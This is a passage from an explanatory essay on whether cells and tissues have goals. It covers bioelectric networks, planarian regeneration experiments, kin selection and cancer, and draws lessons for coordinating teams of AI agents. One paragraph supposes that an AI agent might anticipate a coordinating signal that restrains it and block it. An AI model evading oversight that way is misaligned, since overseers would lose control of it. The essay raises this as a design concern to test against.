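Other critics accept that cells respond cleverly to their surroundings but deny that this is cognition. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams holds that cognition requires representations that are about something, present it under a particular aspect, and can be wrong. Aspect matters because someone who doesn't know that their neighbour is the mayor can want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet their neighbour.

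Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another planarian experiment. Researchers altered the pattern of voltages in one-headed worms, which still looked normal but grew two heads when cut. The pattern matched the body the worm would build after an injury, not the one it had. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the pattern as a representation of a possible future, and regard malformed embryos as cases in which cells misread such patterns.

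The experiment shows that a tissue's present state can determine its future anatomy, but the pins of a music box also determine a tune that it has not yet played. To make a stronger case for goals, researchers would have to show that cells compare the growing body with the pattern and correct the difference. Okasha considers this kind of inner representation, which need not be conscious, the most promising basis for treating goals as objective. He is unsure whether it applies to development. Even if it does, nothing in the worm experiment corresponds to Adams's requirement of an aspect.

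Experiments on rats offer a stricter test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, it was probably pressing because it wanted the food. In a comparable test on a salamander's limb, researchers would have to make a hand worthless to the animal and see whether the limb stopped building one.

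Chis-Ciure and Levin also discuss a review by Loy and colleagues of experiments on learning in single-celled organisms, which found clear limits and some results that other researchers could not replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult, but remain optimistic. They also respond to the philosopher Carrie Figdor, who objects to attributing the same cognitive function to distant lineages without considering how each evolved. They reply that a claim about cognition is a hypothesis about which methods of interacting with a system will work, so it should be judged by whether those methods work. With this reply, they defend the usefulness of cognitive language but give up the claim that cells and people share a single evolved ability.

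### Direction from outside the cell

Babcock and McShea argue that direction comes from a larger structure, or field, that surrounds the thing it directs. Their main example is a dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line by following polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small caps that blocked the view overhead, the beetles lost their way. Their brains were working as before but had no information about direction.

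Babcock and McShea apply the same reasoning to embryos. Chemical gradients much larger than any cell guide a cell back when it strays. The cell's genes help to produce these gradients, but they contain no information about where the cell is or what the embryo needs. Because the gradients are inside the animal, on their view the developing animal directs itself, although its cells are directed from outside. They also hold that following an outside field reduces a thing's agency, so a bacterium swimming up a food gradient has less agency than one that wanders aimlessly and starves.

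Levin and Resnik accept that fields are useful but argue that cells must interpret them using past experience. The two-headed worms support part of this reply, because the same cut led to different bodies depending on the earlier treatment. But the memory of that treatment could be stored in the pattern of voltages across the tissue, which Babcock and McShea could describe as a field.

The dispute affects what a designer would copy. In Friston and colleagues' simulation, every cell carried a model of the whole body. If Babcock and McShea are right about embryos, the parts don't need such a model as long as a shared field guides them. A team of AI agents could coordinate through a common record of the work without any agent knowing the full plan, but its coordination would then depend on the accuracy of that record.

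### Which level has the goal

If there is a goal in a regenerating limb, it might belong to the cells, the limb or the animal. To narrow the choice, Bourrat and Barron ask whether a thing could still maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved to a random place within its normal environment. Many cells could, at least for a time, and so could most animals and many insect colonies. A liver would die unless surgeons reconnected its blood supply. Bourrat and Barron conclude that cells and organisms are candidates for having goals but that tissues and organs mostly are not.

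By this test, the goal of regrowing a limb belongs to the salamander. But the test covers only the goals of survival and reproduction, so the limb could fail it and still have a set point, as a thermostat would.

Okasha treats unity of purpose as a requirement for agency. Biologists often treat an animal as an agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce, with finding food and attracting mates as intermediate goals. This makes sense only if the animal's evolved traits contribute to the same end. If the parts of a system work towards incompatible ends, we can't attribute a single goal to the whole, however capable each part is. Levin and Resnik similarly make a group's agency depend on how well its parts are integrated.

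A team of AI agents becomes an agent itself only to the extent that its members already serve it, so we cannot assume that the team is an agent and infer that they will. The designer has to produce the unity of purpose that biologists find in a healthy animal.

### The sense a design lesson needs

If an office has a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18, each machine undoes the other's work and both run all day. Neither has anything like a mind, but their set points conflict, and a technician can end the conflict by connecting both to one thermostat. Engineers can therefore learn about coordination from systems that have only set points. If tissues keep their cells working together through a shared signal, engineers can copy the sensing, comparison and correction without deciding whether cells think.

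If attributing goals to cells and tissues is only a useful stance, it offers less to engineers designing collectives of AI agents. Treating a limb as if it wanted to be complete may help a biologist choose an experiment, but an engineer still needs to know which signals the cells exchange. If a goal is an evolved function, it explains why the mechanism exists. This matters if cells cooperate partly because of their evolutionary history, since AI agents do not share that history.

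Set points are no longer enough when the parts of a system can form aims about the mechanism that coordinates them. An air conditioner cannot work out that a new thermostat is keeping the room above 18 degrees and then block its signal, but an AI agent that represents its task, the obstacles to it and the people overseeing it might do the equivalent. In cancer, cells do escape the signals that restrain them, but they do so through mutation and selection, without foreseeing the result. Evidence from tissues can therefore support a design for agents that respond to a shared signal as intended. To find out whether the design would also restrain agents that anticipate the signal and plan around it, engineers would have to test it on such agents.

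## Bioelectric signals as the link between cells

Levin's main candidate for the link that carries signals between cells is the bioelectric network, a group of cells whose membrane voltages influence one another, largely through gap junctions. He argues that this coupling binds cells into a larger agent, and that voltage patterns across a tissue store the form it will build. These two claims need separate evidence, because cells could be closely coupled without storing any plan.

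### How a cell sets its voltage

In most animal cells, a pump in the membrane pushes out three sodium ions for every two potassium ions it brings in. Potassium builds up inside the cell, and some leaks out through potassium channels. The escaping ions carry positive charge, which leaves the interior negative and makes it harder for more potassium to leave. According to *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* (2022), the resting voltage depends on how permeable the membrane is to each ion and how strongly that ion is driven across it. If a cell opens sodium channels, positive ions enter and its voltage moves towards zero, or depolarises. If it opens more potassium channels, its voltage usually becomes more negative, or hyperpolarises.

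Nerve cells change their voltage within milliseconds, but the voltage changes that affect growth can take hours. Specialised cells are generally more hyperpolarised than stem cells, according to *Mechanisms Underlying Influence of Bioelectricity in Development*.

Voltage affects genes indirectly. Some calcium channels open when a cell depolarises, and the calcium that enters activates proteins that can switch genes on or off. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* describes one such pathway, involving calcium and mTOR, a protein that helps to control growth, in cells that have not yet specialised. Voltage can also push charged signalling molecules, such as serotonin, from one cell to the next.

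In *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change*, researchers depolarised frog embryos with two very different ion channels and looked for genes that responded to both. A shared response is more likely to come from the change in voltage than from a side effect of one channel. The researchers found related responses in regenerating axolotls and in human stem cells.

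### Two coupled cells

A simple equation describes how gap junctions change the voltage of a cell *i*:

C dVᵢ/dt = −g(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) + G Σⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the cell's voltage and Eᵢ is the resting voltage it would hold alone. The conductance g measures how easily current crosses the cell's own membrane, and G measures how easily it crosses a gap junction. The capacitance C sets how fast the voltage responds. The g term pulls the cell's voltage towards its own resting value, and the G term pulls it towards its neighbours' voltages.

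Suppose cell A has a resting value of −60 mV, cell B has one of −20 mV, and g = 1. With no coupling, each cell stays at its resting value. With G = 2, they settle at −44 and −36 mV. Cell A's membrane then pulls its voltage down with a strength of 1 × 16 and the junction pulls it up with a strength of 2 × 8, so the two cancel.

| Coupling G | Cell A | Cell B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 mV | −20 mV | 40 mV |
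| 0.5 | −50 mV | −30 mV | 20 mV |
| 2 | −44 mV | −36 mV | 8 mV |
| 10 | −41 mV | −39 mV | 2 mV |

The average is −40 mV in every row, but it is not a set point. If a drug lowered cell A's resting value to −80 mV, the average would fall to −50 mV and stay there. Coupling spreads a disturbance among cells, but a tissue needs another mechanism to correct it.

Manicka and Levin (2019), in *Modeling somatic computation with non-neural bioelectric networks*, simulated cells with more of the components of real ones. Voltage affected how open the gap junctions were, and a signalling molecule controlled the ion channels. They trained 100 networks of five cells to depolarise an output cell only when both input cells were depolarised, and 33 of them came within 1 mV of the required voltages. Coupled cells can therefore do more than average their voltages. However, the depolarised state was around +80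 mV, far outside the range in which human cells rest, and Manicka and Levin do not claim that tissues learn by the training method they used. The simulation also does not establish whether tissues use these components in this way.

### Signals without a sender

Levin uses the term "cognitive glue" for any mechanism that binds capable parts into a whole with larger goals. *Bioelectric networks* gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut receive the food, but no single cell experiences both. The rat as a whole associates the two events, so something must connect its cells. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to the brain's biophysical processes. Gap junctions are only one candidate. Levin also mentions diffusing chemicals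 and physical forces, and has since proposed that shared stress signals could play the same role.

In Levin's view, gap junctions are special because their signals are unmarked. A hormone arrives at a receptor on the cell's surface, so the cell can treat it as coming from outside and perhaps ignore it. But when an injury causes a burst of calcium in one cell, some of the calcium can pass through a gap junction into a neighbour. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* explains that nothing about the calcium shows where it came from, so the neighbour responds as if the injury were its own. The neighbour then has a false memory of being injured, though the memory is accurate for the group. Cells connected in this way are as selfish as before, but the self they serve now includes their neighbours. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) concludes that cooperation is "massively favored" among them.

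The coupling equation supports part of this argument. An isolated cell resting at −44 mV has the same voltage as cell A when A is coupled to cell B, so a cell can't determine from voltage alone whether its neighbour is responsible. But a steady current crosses the coupled cell's membrane and none crosses the isolated cell's, a difference that a cell could in principle detect. An injured cell may also have a torn membrane or other damage that its neighbour lacks. To find out whether cells confuse the two sources, researchers could produce the same burst of calcium through a cell's own membrane and through a gap junction, then compare the cell's responses.

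Radiation research provides independent evidence that damage signals pass between coupled cells. Cells that radiation misses can show some of the same effects as cells it hits. *Radiation-induced bystander effect and its clinical implications* describes an experiment in which cells exposed to alpha particles produced fewer mutants when researchers blocked their gap junctions with octanol.

This evidence also shows why unmarked signals don't guarantee cooperation. A cell can receive its neighbour's distress signal and be harmed by it. Cells can also close their gap junctions, and they need to limit what they share to do different jobs. Levin says that too much sharing would make a tissue uniform, as the last row of the table suggests. A full explanation of cooperation therefore has to include why cells keep their junctions open.

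### Two-headed planarians

When someone cuts a planarian in two, cells that were neighbours before the cut build a head on one side of it and a tail on the other. Nogi and Levin (2005), in *Characterization of innexin gene expression and functional roles of gap-junctional communication*, suspected that the cells use gap junctions to detect what is at the far end of the fragment. They cut worms into five pieces, kept the pieces in heptanol, which blocks gap junctions, for two days, and then moved them to clean water. The pieces often grew a head at each end.

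Nogi and Levin scored each worm from 0 for a normal tail to 3 for a complete second head, then converted the group's average to a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 50 could mean that half the worms had two complete heads or that all of them had milder defects, so the scale combines how often the change occurs with how complete it is.

Oviedo, Levin and colleagues followed up the work in 2010 with octanol. As Durant, Morokuma and colleagues recount in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), every fragment the earlier team took from just in front of the tail grew two heads. Silencing three gap junction genes had the same effect, which makes an unrelated side effect of octanol a less likely explanation. The drug left the worms within a day, but the change persisted when they were cut again.

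Durant and colleagues used fragments from the middle of the worm, which respond less consistently. Of 593 fragments that spent three days in octanol, 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had no eyes. The normal-looking worms showed no sign of the drug's effects until the researchers cut them again.

| Worms cut again | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | All two-headed |
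| Normal-looking | Water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking | Octanol | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Normal-looking | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% one-headed |

Durant and colleagues call the normal-looking worms "cryptic". SCH-28080 hyperpolarises planarian tissue by blocking an ion pump. When it returned two-headed worms to one head, they kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting in water. Both the original change and its reversal therefore persisted through later cuts.

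The coupling equation can't explain this persistence. If a drug closes the junctions between cells A and B, their voltages move apart, but they return to −44 and −36 mV as soon as the junctions reopen. A lasting change requires a switch. Suppose cell B has extra channels that open above −40 mV, and that its resting value is −35 mV when they are closed and −20 mV when they are open. Cell A's resting value is still −60 mV.

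With G = 2, the cells settle at −50 and −45 mV, and the extra channels stay closed. When a drug blocks the junctions, cell B rises towards −35 mV. Its extra channels open as it passes −40 mV and take it to −20 mV. After the drug is gone, the cells settle at −44 and −36 mV. Cell B is still above −40 mV, so its channels stay open and the change is permanent. Two genes that keep each other active could store a change equally well, so persistence alone doesn't show the memory is electrical.

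### What the cryptic worms remember

The two-headed worms may not need an electrical memory to regrow two heads. A piece cut from the middle of a two-headed worm comes from a body with no tail, so it would lack any chemical signals that normally spread from a tail, and it could grow two heads for that reason alone. Once SCH-28080 has caused a worm to grow a tail, the tail could restore those signals.

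The cryptic worms are harder to explain, because they have a normal head and tail. Durant and colleagues found that they differed from untreated worms in voltage, but found no difference in the distribution of dividing stem cells or in several genes that mark heads and tails. A fluorescent dye showed that an untreated worm's head is depolarised compared with its tail, and that cryptic worms also have a depolarised region near the tail.

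However, the dye shows only about the outer 50 micrometres of the worm, and Durant and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered gene might also differ. They also measured voltage only in cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads. Without measurements from those that regrew one head, we can't tell whether the pattern predicts how many heads a worm will grow. A stronger test would be to image cryptic worms, predict the result for each one, and then cut them.

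A cryptic worm grows two heads only about a quarter of the time, and two neighbouring pieces of the same worm can develop differently. So if the altered pattern represents a future body, as Chis-Ciure and Levin argue, it is an unreliable predictor of that body. Durant and colleagues' own model attributes the cryptic state to the breakdown of a memory that normally makes one head almost certain. If that model is right, the worm has lost some of the information that prevents two heads and has no stored plan for growing them.

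The memory of head shape seems more durable. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers treated fragments of another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, with octanol. Some grew heads shaped like those of other species, but *Bioelectric networks* reports that the heads eventually returned to their own species' shape. If octanol had rewritten the stored target, the foreign shape should have lasted. The original target must have survived somewhere the drug did not permanently alter, such as the genome or a chemical pattern.

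### Eyes in unusual places

In 2012, Vaibhav Pai and colleagues in Levin's laboratory made frog embryos grow extra eyes by injecting embryonic cells with messenger RNA for ion channels, which changed the cells' voltage. Well-formed eyes appeared in various parts of the tadpoles. *Bioelectric networks* adds that when only a few cells in the tail carried the new channel, they recruited unaltered neighbours to build a lens of normal size.

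Voltage also affects how ordinary eyes develop. Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos*, found that the cells where an eye will form become strongly hyperpolarised, usually on the right side first. When they added a depolarising channel on both sides, it mainly affected the right eye. Yet depolarising channels can also induce extra eyes elsewhere in the embryo. Perhaps eye formation requires a particular range of voltage, which some tissues reach by becoming less negative and others by becoming more negative.

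Levin interprets the recruitment of neighbouring cells as evidence that cells pursue the goal of a complete organ. However, embryonic tissues often release chemicals that change neighbouring cells, as Spemann's experiments on newts showed, and the altered cells might do the same once they had begun to form an eye. Researchers could test this by blocking the known chemical signals for eye formation, leaving the voltage change in place, and checking whether recruitment still occurred.

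### Does voltage instruct form?

Voltage could affect anatomy in several ways. It might be permissive, meaning that growth requires it but it doesn't determine what grows. It might trigger a programme whose details are stored elsewhere. It might be instructive, so that different voltages lead to different structures. A voltage pattern might also store the target form between injuries.

Planarian experiments suggest that voltage influences whether a head or a tail forms, rather than merely permitting regeneration. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that depolarising fragments can produce two heads, while hyperpolarising them can produce none. Hyperpolarisation also made some two-headed worms grow tails, so it did more than prevent heads from forming. If regeneration only needed a normal voltage, any large disturbance should simply spoil it,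 instead of having these different effects.

That choice contains little information. Each end of a fragment either grows a head or doesn't, so two bits can record the outcome. Specifying where the eyes go and how the brain is wired takes far more. In experiments on regrowing frogs' legs, the cells already had what they needed to make toes and nerves, and a change in voltage triggered the growth. The change "contained no information about those structures", according to Physics Today's *bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure*. The induced eyes also fit this description.

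*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) makes a more limited claim, that voltage patterns "store rough anatomical setpoints". Its main example is the "electric face", a pattern of voltages that appears in a frog embryo before its face does and marks where the eyes and mouth will form. Altering the pattern changes the face in predictable ways, so the pattern probably carries information about position. But it lasts only while the face is forming, and something must produce it, so it could be an intermediate step between earlier signals and the genes that build the face rather than a lasting record of what a face should be.

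Chemical signals can change the body plan without electrical treatment. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* describes planarians that grew heads all around their edges after researchers silenced the gene for β-catenin, a protein that relays a chemical signal called Wnt. Yet Durant and colleagues report that SCH-28080, a drug that changes cells' voltage, suppresses extra heads even in these worms. A planarian therefore needs both a suitable voltage and a suitable chemical signal to grow a head, but the experiment doesn't show which of them stores the body plan.

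Octanol makes it harder to separate the two because it blocks both kinds of signal. Nerves are a further complication. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019) presents a model that combines gradients of signalling chemicals with a role for nerves. The model reproduces the results of ten disturbances, including one-headed and two-headed worms. If such a model can also account for the cryptic worms, voltage would not need to be the store.

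Mechanical force can act through voltage too. Some ion channels open when the membrane stretches, so stretching a tissue can depolarise its cells. Researchers could hold the cells' voltage constant while stretching the tissue, then change the voltage without stretching it. If only the change in voltage altered growth, voltage would be the effective signal. If stretching still altered growth at a constant voltage, force would also be able to affect growth without changing voltage.

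In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the philosopher Rorot (2026) warns that researchers can make two errors when they assign a function such as storing information to one mechanism. They may overlook the mechanism's other functions, and they may miss contributions from parts that stay constant throughout the experiment. Ion channels, for example, also serve a cell's metabolism. Every worm in these experiments had the same genome, so the genome could supply most of the plan without causing any differences between worms.

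### Findings from other laboratories

Levin co-authored all the experiments on two-headed planarians and induced eyes described above. Even the evidence for how often two-headed worms normally arise comes largely from his group's records. After the group reported a two-headed planarian among worms that had travelled in space, critics argued that such worms also arise naturally. In response, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* cited the group's observations of many thousands of *Dugesia japonica* over 17 years. The critics had no figures for that species, and the natural rate would have to be extraordinarily high to explain why 23% of the cryptic worms grew two heads.

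Other researchers have found that electricity influences growth, but not that it stores a body plan. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams applied electrical signals to control which end of a planarian fragment became the head, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*. Rorot describes how Gürol Süel's group found in 2015 that bacteria in a biofilm coordinate their metabolism with waves of potassium ions. The bacteria have no gap junctions, so cells can coordinate electrically by sending signals through the space outside them.

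*Bioelectric state transitions enable de novo feather bud formation in developing skin* (2026), from a group at the University of Southern California, describes an experiment closely comparable to the induced eyes. The researchers changed the voltage of developing skin in a region that normally has no feathers, and feather buds formed there. They conclude that the change restored the skin's ability to respond to feather-forming signals. This supports the view that voltage is a condition or trigger for growth, and that the instructions for building a feather come at least partly from elsewhere.

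## Why cells serve the body

Cells can close their gap junctions, so electrical coupling alone does not explain why they keep cooperating. Evolutionary biologists look for the answer in a cell's interests, meaning how its behaviour affects the number of copies of its genes in later generations. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the cells that make eggs or sperm carry nearly the same genes. Whatever helps the body reproduce therefore also passes on copies of the skin cell's genes.

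### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton gave a condition for natural selection to favour altruism, meaning behaviour that costs the actor offspring and gives others more:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the actor loses and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how genetically similar the two are, compared with the average for all the individuals that interact. It is 1 for clones and 0 for two individuals that are no more alike than average.

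Suppose a virus infects one cell in a clump of cells that can all still reproduce. If the cell survives, it will leave two descendants, but the virus will spread and its neighbours will leave ten fewer. If it kills itself at once, it loses its two descendants (c = 2) and saves its neighbours' ten (b = 10). Selection favours dying when rb is greater than c, where r is the cell's relatedness to its neighbours. Among clones, r is 1 and rb is 10, so selection favours dying. If r is only 0.1, rb is 1 and selection favours staying alive. At 0.2, selection favours neither. *The Meaning of Death* applies the same reasoning to single-celled parasites that kill themselves, and notes that in an infection by a single clone, the benefit to the other parasites only has to exceed the loss to the one that dies.

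The relatedness that matters is at the gene that controls the behaviour. In *Multicellularity in animals*, Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out that a cell's neighbours lack its new mutation, so relatedness (r) is 0 for that gene even if the cells are otherwise identical. One mutation that stops a cell from dying can therefore bring it into conflict with its own clones.

Theorists disagree about how much Hamilton's rule explains. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form applies to every case of natural selection, even among unrelated individuals, so it may describe a change without identifying the cause. Experiments that raise or lower relatedness are better evidence of cause than the formula is.

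### How a body limits conflict

| Mechanism | Conflict it suppresses |
|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Between genetically different cell lineages in one body |
| Early separation of reproductive cells | Over which cells become eggs and sperm |
| Programmed cell death | Between a damaged or infected cell and its neighbours |
| Limits on division | Between a lineage that keeps multiplying and the tissue around it |
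| Competition between cells | Between weak and healthy cells over places in a tissue |
| Immune surveillance | Between the body and cells that have escaped its other controls |

A species has a single-cell bottleneck if each new body grows from one cell, such as a fertilised egg. The body's cells are then genetically identical until new mutations arise. If the egg carries a mutation that makes cells selfish, every cell in the new body inherits it, so the selfish cells have no cooperators to exploit and the body competes badly with others.

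Many animals also set aside their germline, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. The worm *C. elegans* does so after four cell divisions and humans within several weeks of fertilisation. When researchers remove these cells from a *C. elegans* embryo, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. A selfish mutation in a worm's skin or gut would die with the worm. A body cell therefore loses almost nothing by being altruistic, because it had no chance of founding a new body anyway.

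Conflict can continue inside the germline. Some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so the mutant cells produce a growing share of a man's sperm as he ages. Howe and colleagues describe how these mutations cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them and so carry them in every cell.

The other mechanisms act on cells during the body's life. The National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) notes that specialised cells can divide only a limited number of times and that they undergo planned death. The limit on division caps a lineage's growth even if a mutation has loosened its other controls. Bodies also confine stem cells to niches, small sites that support them.

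Competition between cells is usually a form of quality control. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) explains that healthy cells in a developing fruit fly's wing cause weaker neighbours to self-destruct. When the cells are clones, the loser's genes also benefit if a healthier cell replaces it. But a mutation can turn a cell into a "super-competitor" that overgrows normal tissue, so competition works against the body if the strongest competitor is not the most useful cell.

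Howe and colleagues compare niches and immune surveillance to policing in honey bee colonies, where workers remove eggs that other workers have laid. They doubt that policing alone could suppress conflict enough to produce a new kind of organism.

### Slime moulds and fungi

The amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* live alone until they run out of food. Thousands then gather and build a fruiting body. About 20% die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores at the top. Genetic relatedness within wild fruiting bodies averages 0.98, so the cells that die in the stalk are usually helping near-clones reproduce.

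Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues lowered that relatedness in the laboratory. They kept 24 lines for 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, and mixed a million spores thoroughly at the start of each round. A new mutant was therefore mostly among amoebae without its mutation. By the end, 19 of the lines cheated their ancestor, contributing more than their share of spores when the researchers mixed the two. On average, 31% of amoebae could no longer build a fruiting body on their own.

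Mutants that could not form fruiting bodies probably spread by cheating, rather than by feeding or growing better as single cells. In *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) examined lines that had evolved without ever forming fruiting bodies, and found that such mutants hardly increased in them.

But cheating does not explain every change at low relatedness. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains. One strain took over all the populations at high relatedness and three dominated at low relatedness, but differences in cheating did not explain the difference in outcome.

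Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, one that could fuse with other individuals (low relatedness) and one that could not (high relatedness). Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse. In the other, spore yield fell threefold on average as cheats spread.

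Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how Strassmann, Queller and Sara Fox grew 90 lines of amoebae for almost a thousand generations while shielding them from selection. No line lost the ability to fruit, so mutations that remove it must be rare. The researchers calculated that the descendants of one amoeba could divide for at least 100 generations before cheats caused cooperation to break down. About 45 doublings would produce the 36 trillion cells of a human body, though many human cells are replacements and have gone through more divisions. The calculation also covers only the loss of fruiting, and animal cells can become selfish in other ways.

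### Fused sea squirts

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* grows as a colony of small bodies with a shared blood supply. When two colonies touch, their blood vessels can join, but only if the colonies share at least one variant of a gene called *fuhc*. Most populations have more than 300 variants, according to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, so the rule mostly restricts fusion to relatives. Fusion still lowers relatedness, because the partners are not clones.

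Germline stem cells can then travel from one colony to the other. In 15% of the compatible pairs that Fentress and De Tomaso tested, all the testes in both colonies came to contain only one partner's sperm. The losing colony kept feeding and maintaining bodies that passed on the winner's genes. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that even when one partner absorbs the other, the absorbed colony's germline cells often survive and take over some or all of its partner's gonads.

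The stem cells of both partners follow the same chemical signal to the developing gonads, but the winner's cells migrate faster and in larger clusters. Following the same signal therefore doesn't stop one lineage from exploiting the other.

### Tumours that spread between animals

An ordinary tumour dies with its host, so its cells can evolve only during the host's lifetime. A few tumours outlive their hosts because their living cells infect other animals. One arose in a dog or wolf more than 10,000 years ago and has since spread to every continent, according to *The role of MHC genes in contagious cancer*. Tasmanian devils pass tumour cells to each other by biting. In at least ten species of clams and other bivalves, the cells travel through seawater, as *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* describes.

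The tumour's cells are not clones of the new host's cells, and their genes can persist after the host dies. The host's immune system should recognise the tumour cells as foreign. Cells display proteins called MHC, which mark infected or cancerous cells for destruction by immune cells. The dog tumour and the older of two devil tumours display less MHC. *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* reports that these tumours could provoke an immune response again when researchers restored their MHC. However, the newer devil tumour does display MHC, so it must have another way to survive.

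These failures of policing differ greatly in how deadly they are. Siddle and Kaufman (2014), in *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, report that dogs' immune systems usually control or clear the tumour after a period of growth, whereas devil facial tumour disease kills nearly every animal that catches it. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* reports that devil populations have fallen by up to 80%.

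### Peto's paradox

If every cell has a small chance of becoming cancerous, a larger animal should have a higher risk. Suppose a small animal has a 20% lifetime risk. An animal with 100 times as many cells, each just as risky, would have about a two in ten billion chance of avoiding cancer (0.8<sup>100</sup>). Yet elephants and whales survive. This mismatch between expected and observed cancer rates across species is called Peto's paradox, after Richard Peto. Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that the expectation does hold within our own species, since taller people have more cancer.

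Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found that larger land vertebrates get more cancer than smaller ones. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto expected risk to rise with the number of cells, so finding some increase does not refute the paradox. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise argues that the observed rise is far smaller than the predicted one. The two sides disagree more about whether to call this a paradox than about the biology, because Butler and colleagues also conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their body size changed.

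Elephants may owe part of that control to the gene TP53, which helps damaged cells kill themselves. The human genome has one copy of the gene, and people inherit a version of it from each parent. Those with one defective version have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to *Peto's Paradox*. *TP53 copy number expansion* reports 20 copies in the elephant genome and finds that the extra ones appeared as the elephant lineage evolved larger bodies. Elephant cells also kill themselves more readily than human cells after DNA damage.

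Extra copies of TP53 probably don't fully explain why elephants get so little cancer. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but *Aging* reports that Asian elephants seem to get more tumours than African savanna elephants. Both species have about 20 extra copies, so the number of copies can't explain the difference.

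### How new individuals arise

In a major transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that conflict between cells shaped this process. Suppose a mutation makes a cell lineage commit to the germline earlier than its rivals. That lineage will make the eggs and sperm, so the next generation will inherit the mutation. Competition between lineages could thus produce an early separation of germline from body, which later prevents such competition. But sponges, planarians and many other animals have cells throughout life that can form both body and germline, so a complex animal doesn't need an early separation.

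Richard Michod's account centres on the division of labour. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* explains that when cells specialise in either survival or reproduction, fitness becomes a property of the group. In the green alga *Volvox* and its relatives, for example, a cell can't swim and reproduce at the same time for long. In *Gonium*, every cell alternates between the two tasks, while in *Volvox* some cells swim and others reproduce. A swimming cell in *Volvox* has no offspring of its own, so its genes spread only if the colony does well.

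Queller and Strassmann give more weight to the bottleneck, which makes cells related enough for such sacrifices to evolve. Queller also distinguishes transitions that join similar things, as multicellularity does, from those that join different things. The complex cell is an example of the second kind. It arose when one microbe took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria. The partners were unrelated but came to reproduce together. Their interests still differ in some ways. The National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) notes that only mothers pass on mitochondria, so selection on mitochondria favours daughters over sons.

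### Learning among the parts

The computer scientist Richard Watson thinks these accounts are circular. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI* calls this problem the "paradox of individuality". Selection between bodies can't explain how bodies first arose, because there were none to select, and selection between cells should not favour giving up independence. *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* (Watson and Levin, 2023) proposes that relationships between cells can become organised much as connections in a neural network do during learning. In one simple kind of learning, units that are often active together develop stronger connections, without any signal about how well the whole network performs.

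*Design for an Individual* develops the idea using tasks in which two cells have to differ. Suppose each cell receives the following payoff:

| | Neighbour swims | Neighbour reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Cell swims | 0 | 1 |
| Cell reproduces | 1 | 0 |

If neighbours swim half the time, a cell that always swims scores 0.5 on average, and so does one that always reproduces. A cell that does the opposite of its neighbour always scores 1. Selection on single cells can therefore favour sensitivity to neighbours, which gives the pair an ability that neither cell has alone.

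In this game both cells receive the same payoff, so neither sacrifices anything. If only the reproducing cell gained, each would do better by leaving the swimming to the other, unless they were closely related. The proposal therefore explains coordination better than it explains sacrifice. *Design for an Individual* also acknowledges that the existing model of how this sensitivity evolves has only two cells and assumes they are related. Nobody has yet shown that selection on the parts alone can organise larger networks in this way.

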